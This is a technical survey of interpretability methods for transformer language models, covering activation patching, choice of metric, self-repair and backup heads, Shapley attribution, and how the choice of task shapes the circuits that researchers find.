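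Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and a wide range of changes for confirming a proposed circuit. To confirm a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and check that the behaviour remains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that scores circuits this way. Each input has a fixed corrupted counterpart so that the results are comparable.

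The severity of a test also depends on how often each variable is swapped. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) points out that swapping each variable in a proposed explanation with probability 0.1 tests the explanation under mild disturbance, while a probability of 0.5 is a much more severe test. A score from one doesn't support a claim about the other. Asiaee also warns against checking results as they come in and stopping when they look good. With the simplest bound in the paper, 738 randomly chosen tests are enough to estimate an average recovery to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, but only if the researcher fixes that number in advance.

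### Which output to measure

In the worked network, noising S or M halves E but leaves y unchanged. A researcher who measured only y would conclude that neither state matters, even though both affect E. Probabilities can also hide effects when they saturate. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to an answer's raw score might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

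This affects the evidence about factual recall. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of patching MLPs at the subject's last token with that at its middle tokens. After a swap, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. The last token's special role in causal tracing therefore depends a good deal on the choice of metric.

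Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the score of the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that do this to the correct name. After a swap, that name has an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads when they measured probability but found both with the logit difference. Asiaee's version of the recovery score has a similar problem. It replaces negative values with 0, so a patch that makes the result worse gets the same score as one that has no effect.

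The logit difference can also make damage look like recovery. In the corrupted run, the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they recommend checking the two answers separately and comparing several metrics. Accuracy is a reasonable metric for confirming a complete circuit but a poor one for exploring, because a component that contributes a third of the effect may never change the answer by itself.

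### Patching part of a state

The state at "table" contains much more than the number of the subject, so replacing all of it may change several things at once. Researchers can instead replace only the part that lies along a chosen direction v, a vector of length 1:

patched state = old state + (v · other state − v · old state) v

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching a single neuron is a special case of patching along a direction v. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds v by training, adjusting it until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

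Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. Their example is a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. The output is a sum of these units with weights 0, 2 and 1, so it equals x. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

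Suppose we now patch along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The three units become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, although the third unit still has its old value. The difference in the first unit, which normally has no effect, has activated the second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. For indirect object identification, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained one direction in an MLP and another in the residual stream to change this information at the last position. The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name.

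| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that its readers ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that the MLP's output matrix discards. Replacing the MLP's whole state slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction that strongly changed the output after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They also found MLP directions in the largest GPT-2 that changed the model's answers to factual prompts. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that apparently don't store it.

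In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object that these are discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They argue that the test for an illusion would also reject the third unit in the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the real route. If we remove the part of that unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

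However, the 1.8 comes from using the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patch give 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss even greater. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one combination of the three units. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in their example, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles.

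Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a shift of nearly half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the experiments with facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair.

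The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2's MLP, because a direction that works whatever the layer has learned is poor evidence that the layer does the job. In practice, both groups locate the information about name order in the residual stream after layer 8. Wu and colleagues' patch there produced the intended answer in about 70% of cases, and their search found hardly any of the information in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because every update to a position passes through it.

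A successful patch shows that a state can affect the output, but not that it normally does. In the worked network, E is 0 after layer 1 on both the clean and the corrupted input. Copying in a 1 from a third input, where E starts at 1, would raise y from 0 to 1 in the corrupted run, even though no information from S passes through that state. To show that a state normally affects the output, a researcher must also show that it differs between ordinary inputs and that later components respond to that same difference.

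### Interventions and counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often draw stronger causal conclusions from patching than it supports. They use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three kinds of question. Associational questions are about whether two things occur together, interventional questions are about what happens when we change something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. On their account, patching answers interventional questions, usually as an average over many prompts. "The model answered 'Paris' here because of this state" is a counterfactual claim and needs more evidence. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported.

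They are right about averages, because an average recovery of 0.5 could mean 0.5 on every prompt, or 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and we can't infer from it what happened on any one prompt. But a researcher can also patch the particular prompt they want to explain. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals is to infer the unobserved background conditions of the case, change the variable, and recompute with the same conditions. The first step is hard for a patient or an economy, but in a neural network there is nothing to infer because, as Asiaee notes, the input and the intervention together fix every activation and the output. So rerunning the prompt with one state changed seems to answer the counterfactual question about that change.

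It is less clear which change to test. In the worked network, M always equals S after layer 1 if only S's starting value varies. Noising M alone sets M to 0 while S is 1, a combination that none of these inputs produces. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) avoids such combinations by changing the input and letting the change pass through the unmodified network. This keeps the states consistent with one another but gives up some of patching's ability to change one state at a time.

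The argument also depends on what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean. Joshi and colleagues call a component necessary if setting it to zero would have changed the output for a specific input. Heimersheim and Nanda call it necessary if replacing it with its value from a corrupted input breaks the behaviour. The two definitions give the same result in the worked network, where the corrupted values are all 0. They can give different results in a real model, because a state of all zeros may disrupt much more than a state from "The key that the man left on the table".

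They differ more in how they use "sufficient". Heimersheim and Nanda mean that restoring a state is enough to bring the behaviour back. Joshi and colleagues mean that changing it is enough to shift the output on average, which would include breaking the behaviour. If we corrupt both S and M in the worked network, y falls from 1 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda would call the pair necessary, but under Joshi and colleagues' definition the same result shows that it is sufficient. So their claim that patching establishes sufficiency but not necessity does not mean that denoising works and noising doesn't. They recommend noising as a step towards establishing necessity, even though it is an intervention and, by their own rule, interventions cannot support counterfactual claims.

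Their warning against calling a component "the mechanism" holds under either set of definitions. Noising shows that S and M are each necessary when y = max(0, E − 1), and denoising shows that each is sufficient with the original output.

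## Self-repair and redundant routes

Removing a route that carries information can leave a model's output almost unchanged. Other routes may already carry the same content, as the two routes do in the worked network, or later components may change their output in response to the removal. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes these cases with two terms from the literature on causation: overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the effect, and preemption, where a backup would have produced the effect if the actual cause had failed.

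Suppose two heads both copy the plural from "keys" to "table", and either copy is enough to make the model choose "are". Removing either head alone does not change that choice, even though both carry the information. Now suppose the second head copies the plural only when the first does not. Removing the first head still does not change the choice, but the second head carries no information about the plural in an ordinary run.

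### Direct effect, total effect and repair

A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, with every other component held constant. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the component's output and let all later layers recompute. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that only components at the last position can have a direct effect, because information from earlier positions must pass through an attention head to reach the last one. Studies that compare the two effects therefore cover only the last step of a route between positions.

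Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the self-repair of an ablated head as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's raw score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head had a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the head was helping and the result is negative, later components have also got worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

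The formula can give a positive result even if no other component has responded. In the worked network, the cap turns E = 2 into y = 1, the same as multiplying it by 0.5. At that scale, the messages from S and M each have a direct effect of 0.5. If we remove one message and leave the other unchanged, E falls to 1, the cap no longer shrinks it, and y stays at 1. The self-repair is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, all due to the cap.

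### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had found three name mover heads in the circuit. To check for others, they removed all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that used three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

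Wang and colleagues then searched for heads that directly affected the output after the removal, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

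In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what the backups contribute. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct effect from 0.57 to 1.68, while the model's logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. So the backups make up for part of the loss, but they already had some direct effect before the name movers were removed.

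The eight backup heads also differ from one another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that three of the four that most resemble name movers affected the output about equally whether or not the name movers were working. Once the name movers were gone, another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The label "backup" fits these two heads much better than the first three.

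McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of a whole attention layer at the last position with outputs from 15 other prompts, and compared every layer's direct effect before and after. In their examples, an attention layer above the ablated one increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less after the replacement.

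These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the lost direct effect and the response explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response came from the MLPs. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

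The MLPs' response is not really a repair, because no other component replaces the contribution that was removed. If one component adds 1 to a score and a later one reads that output and subtracts 0.7, the pair adds 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3. This drop accurately measures the first component's net contribution.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

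Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads in several Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B on general text, mostly using a million tokens for each of the smaller models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and usually analysed the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but removing these heads still lowered the score.

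The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Later components sometimes made up for little of the loss and sometimes more than made up for it, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token did not clearly correlate with the change in score.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division shrinks everything else less. For a head with no components after it, the change in score is

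Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation. If S/S′ is 1.02, the original score is 10 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The self-repair is 0.19, although no later component exists to carry it out.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the unrestricted values were too extreme to average, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

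Rushing and Nanda traced other repair to individual MLP neurons that normally oppose a head's output. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

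### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' outputs in steps towards their values for the opposite statement, rather than deleting them, and measured the contribution of 81 later components, such as neurons and parts of heads.

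They write the size of the step as a dose λ, which is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite statement's value. Between 1 and −1, a component's contribution followed an approximately straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those 68. Ahmad and colleagues argue that components with a negative slope always oppose the signal, and that apparent self-repair is this opposition weakening as the signal weakens.

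The dose also shows why different kinds of ablation can give different results. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Replacing 3 with 1 gives a dose of −1, but replacing it with 0 gives a dose of −2, which goes past the false value. Zero ablation would then push the model towards "false" more strongly than the false statement does, instead of only removing the information about truth.

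A real backup could also produce a straight line. With own = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 at the midpoint, as a dormant backup would. Better evidence for standing opposition is that several of these components already worked against the correct verdict before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues tested one main task and chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so opposing components may be less common elsewhere. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, as removing a head does.

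Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name in indirect object identification, then split the resulting repair into weaker suppression of the name, changes in other components, and normalisation. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the repair in the logit difference was 0.97, of which weaker suppression supplied 0.32 and other components 0.51.

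Larger models repaired less of the damage. When a removal took away a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit difference, Pythia-410M repaired about 0.55, leaving its logit difference slightly higher than before. Pythia-12B repaired only about 0.12. A major reason is that the suppressing heads normally lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to release. The trend is encouraging for knockout studies of larger models, but it was measured on one task and only in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

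### When a single removal gives a lower bound

Removing one route measures what it adds when all the others are working. If the routes duplicate one another, each adds less when more of the others are present, so a single removal gives a lower bound on what the route adds in any combination.

Name movers in GPT-2 small show how low the bound can be. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised one name mover, the logit difference fell by 0.29, whereas denoising the same head raised it by 2.58. They call this gap an interaction, because the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

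The bound fails when routes have to act together, as the two routes do when the output is max(0, E − 1). Removing either route then lowers the output by 1, so the two losses add up to 2, twice the entire output. GPT-2's circuit has similar dependencies. Some heads detect that a name is repeated and pass its position to other heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs of heads across these two groups, and in every pair, removing one head made the other less important. Adding their separate effects would therefore count some of the same effect twice.

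Like a knockout, a removal can also overstate a route's contribution by putting the model into an unnatural state. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later components may depend on a head's average output, even if that average carries no information about the current sentence. Setting the head's output to zero would then hurt the model's performance for reasons unrelated to the name.

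### Removing routes together

One way to account for redundancy is to remove several routes at once. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, did this in ten small transformers trained to sort numbers, choosing components with large gradients but little individual importance. Removing one component reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8.

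Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss from several components with the loss from one. The ten models had 35 such attention heads in total, so the individual losses add up to a predicted drop of about 11 points per model. The joint loss is still about four times that, though it ranged from 10 to 73 points.

Choosing which routes to remove together is hard because there are so many combinations. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 26 heads in the published circuit have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit and the full model would respond alike to the same removals. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads suggested that they would. But when a search built up the set of removed heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, the two differed by 3.09,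 or 87% of the original logit difference.

Ablating more heads can do less damage than ablating fewer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with outputs from corrupted prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but favour the wrong name when its outputs are replaced. A joint ablation therefore measures the effect of one particular combination of heads, which is not an upper bound on the effect of ablating fewer of them.

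Gong and colleagues narrow the search for backups by starting from a known set of heads. They measure every other head's effect with that set present and with it removed, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. When the known set was the name movers, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model, a version of AtP\*. The ranking requires two evaluations per candidate, plus two shared by all candidates.

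Researchers must already know the main route to use this method. It also worked less well on other groups of heads and prompts. In 12 such tests, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Backups found this way are also relevant to global availability. A head that starts to copy a name when another head fails already had access to the name but did not use it. This case shows availability only for the same task, however.

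### Holding later components constant

Researchers can prevent self-repair by fixing later components at their values from the clean run. Gupta and colleagues did this for the heads that responded most to the damage and for two heads that suppress the correct name. The table gives the resulting drops in logit difference.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Drop with normal responses | Drop with backups held | Drop with backups and suppressing heads held |
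|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the drop in the last column was close to the direct effect, so holding these heads fixed revealed nearly all of the hidden loss. In Pythia-2.8B, the drop was twice the direct effect. Holding some heads fixed changes what later components receive, and those components can make the result worse.

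Holding everything after the removed component at its clean value, including the normalisation factor, gives exactly the direct effect, but it also blocks the component's ordinary influence on later layers. In the worked network, suppose we stop M from reading S in layer 1 but hold E's layer-2 update at its clean value. E still ends at 2, so the route through M appears to contribute nothing. Researchers measuring flow between positions therefore have to choose which later responses count as repair and which belong to the route.

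Holding only the normalisation factor fixed is a smaller intervention. When Gong and colleagues did this, their ranking of backups improved from 94% to 98%, so the signal they used did not come from normalisation.

Resampling (noising with a state from another input) keeps a component's output within a range the model produces and usually changes the residual stream's norm less than zero ablation does. But McGrath and colleagues found that results differed substantially between replacement prompts, so they averaged over 15, which requires 15 runs per ablation. Later components can also still change their outputs in response to the ablation.

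### Averaging over combinations

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. If routes are added one at a time, starting with none working, the Shapley value of route i is the change in output when i is added, averaged over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to neurons in 2020.

In the worked network, the direct route from S and the route through M can be added in either order. The first route added raises y from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each route therefore has a Shapley value of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, although removing either one alone leaves y unchanged. The two values add up to 1, the full effect of S on y.

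| Output | Drop when one route is removed | Output with only one route | Shapley value of each route |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = min(1, E) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y = E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = max(0, E − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first and last rows have the same Shapley values, although either route is enough in one and both are necessary in the other, so it is better to report the Shapley value together with the single removals. The Shapley value also averages over combinations with most of the model switched off, where unnatural states are a serious problem.

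An exact calculation for n routes needs the output for all 2ⁿ combinations. Researchers can sample random orders instead, but for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a thousand orders would still take about 143,000 ablated runs per prompt.

Shapley values can be the same for redundancy and self-repair, even when they are calculated exactly. Suppose the direct route produces y = 1, and a backup produces the same output only when the direct route fails. The output is 1 with either route or both, and 0 with neither, as in the worked network. The backup therefore also gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although it carries nothing while the direct route works. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look at the intact run, where M's message to E is 1 in the worked network and the backup's message would be 0 in this one.

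## How the choice of task changes the measured flow

Ablations, patches and Shapley values all measure an effect on some output. The researcher chooses the output and the prompts, which together make up the task. A connection can be essential for one task and make no difference to another.

Suppose the worked network has a second task, whose output z is the final value of M. With nothing blocked, y and z are both 1. If we stop M from reading S in layer 1, y stays at 1 but z falls to 0. If we instead stop E from reading S and M in layer 2, y falls to 0 and z stays at 1. A researcher who measured only y would conclude that the model did not need M's copy of S.

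### What a pair of prompts can reveal

Patching detects only differences between sentences. The "keys" and "key" sentences both contain "man", so comparing them can't trace the information that "man" is singular. To study that, a researcher would need a version with "men".

In the worked network, suppose S starts at 1 in both runs, while M starts at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. Patching S then changes nothing, although S supplies all of E's value in the run where M starts at 0.

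The number of components that seem important also depends partly on how varied the prompts are. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a narrow set of prompts makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

Small changes in wording can change the circuit, as Franco and colleagues found with the order of names in GPT-2. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) sorted prompts into groups with similar circuits. In Qwen2.5-7B, passive sentences formed their own group, as did sentences with three people, but the two name orders shared a group. In another task, separating list items with commas or full stops made no difference. So it is hard to predict which changes will matter, and they may differ with the model or the tracing method.

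### Circuits that several tasks share

If every task had its own circuit, we would learn little about the rest of the model by mapping one. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether tasks share circuit components in GPT-2 Medium. They compared indirect object identification with Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

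Of the 32 heads ranked among the most important for either task, 25 were important for both. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to direct the heads that copy the answer. The repetition marks the name to avoid in the names task and the object to look up in the colours task.

The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The heads that steer it away from the wrong name were active here too, but they suppressed all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit work as it does for names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because they used their understanding of one task to correctly predict how to repair another. They also note that the published circuit for comparing numbers shares almost nothing with the one for names.

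Overlap between two tasks' circuits is weaker evidence because the tasks can share components that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. With a method based on integrated gradients, ablating the task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage when the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs. When they consisted of individual MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points.

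But the neurons varied much more between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. The attribution method also mattered more than the task. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, whereas one method applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56.

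These results are a good reason to distrust overlap figures, but they apply less to flow between positions. Of the 17 components that all six circuits shared in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLPs, which move no information between positions, and three were heads, one of which was an attention sink. Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, counted only heads.

Tasks that share an answer format can also appear to share a mechanism. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that heads selected on symbolic prompts also affect the answers to prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt have yes-or-no answers, so the heads might handle the evidence or only the answer. The paper concludes from earlier studies that researchers shouldn't assume in advance whether a mechanism will be reused in a new setting.

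### Several circuits for one task

Finding different circuits doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

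As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, but only up to about four functions. These networks have no attention, so the exact counts don't apply to language models.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and the researchers varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequencies had an average overlap of 0.37. Repeating the search with new words of the same frequency gave an overlap of 0.39, so most of the difference came from the search itself rather than from word frequency.

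They also took the connections that appeared in the circuit for only one frequency range and tested them on the other ranges. The connections improved performance on those ranges 81–97% as much as on their own. As a check, they trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept or removed each connection at all token positions at once, so their result can't rule out that information about rare and common words takes different routes between positions.

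Circuits can also differ between models that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that all perform the same task with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the relevant variable contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

### Seven uses of two pieces of information

The most direct way to study the effect of the task is to keep the information constant and change what the model must do with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two such experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both concern the J-space, the part of the model's activations built from directions that make the model more likely to say particular words.

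In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or detect whether the passage switched languages partway through. At the question's tokens, the researchers then swapped the J-space direction for the actual language with the direction for another language, such as Spanish with French.

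The language's name was readable in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap changed the answers in only two. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French" instead of "Spanish". When asked questions that depended on the language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author, and the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. In the other two tasks, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the Spanish text.

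The two unchanged results need some caution. The swap did not change the states at the passage's own tokens, so the model could still read Spanish from those while continuing the text. In the detection task, the question tokens might represent both Spanish and French. Swapping them would then leave both in place, and "Yes" would still be the right answer.

The other experiment used eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. The model had to continue the passage with breaks in the right places, state how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. It did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. This time, the swap covered every token position.

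When the model was only continuing the text, numbers were almost never readable in the J-space. In one example, they appeared at 20 positions when the model had to state the count, and at more when it had to give the first letter. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the stated count from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S. The swap did not move the line breaks, but this adds little, because exchanging two inactive directions changes almost nothing.

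| Task | Information needed | Readable in the J-space | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author or currency | Language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Language | Yes | No |
| Detect a switch of language | Language | Yes | No |
| Break lines at the right width | Character count | Almost never | No |
| State the count | Character count | Yes | Yes |
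| Give the count's first letter | Character count | Yes | Yes |

Information is present if the model has it in any form, readable if a researcher can decode it from the activations, and used if changing it changes the answer. The model did well on all seven tasks, so the information must have been present in each. It was readable in the J-space in six tasks, and the model demonstrably used the J-space copy in four.

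The model uses character counts without the J-space when handling line breaks, but it needs the J-space to use them when answering the first-letter question. A study of only one of these tasks would therefore lead to a conclusion about the J-space that doesn't hold for the other.

The count is also hard to fit to the definition of global availability, which requires that many processes can use content once it is represented. The model represented the count in some form while breaking lines, but other tasks used it only after a question had brought it into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found the same with grammar. When predicting the next word of a passage, the model respected the tense, but the word "past" appeared in the J-space only when the question was about the time of the events.

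### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's contents and tested the model on fourteen tasks. At each token position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-space directions. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output words, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its ability to say the answer. Heavier ablations covered more layers.

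| Result of heavy ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a text, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Questions with an unstated intermediate step, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher |

The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The ablation reduced the model's performance much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Written steps can carry intermediate results from one token to the next, so the model has less to hold in the J-space.

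On the questions with an unstated intermediate step, heavy ablation reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. This fits the idea that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, but the affected and unaffected tasks also differ in format. Ablation hurt performance on trivia but not on multiple-choice questions, though both require recall. Most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose from a few possible answers or copy one from the text. The ablation spared the most likely outputs, which may have helped on those tasks because the possible answers would often be among them.

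### Information a model encodes but may not use

A model can also fail at a task even when it seems to have the information it needs. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied 100 questions with a hidden constraint like this. For each question, they wrote a second version in which the constraint no longer applied and a third that stated it outright.

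The paired versions were important because, with only the original questions, a model that always chooses the cautious answer would look as if it had understood the constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 89% of the original questions correctly but only 60% of those without the constraint. In seven of the fourteen models, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the constraint no longer applied.

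Li and colleagues examined two open models more closely. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the state at the last token whether the constraint applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then took the last-token state from the version of the question that stated the constraint and patched it into the original question.

In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the tempting one by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch changed this relative log-probability by only −0.07. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the constraint but does not pass it on to its decision.

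The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. GPT-OSS-20B answered 94% of the questions correctly when the prompt stated the constraint, up from 77%, so the statement did affect its answers. The patch covered only the last position in one layer, and the information may have reached the answer through other positions, in later layers, or while the model was writing its response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers might work where patching one failed.

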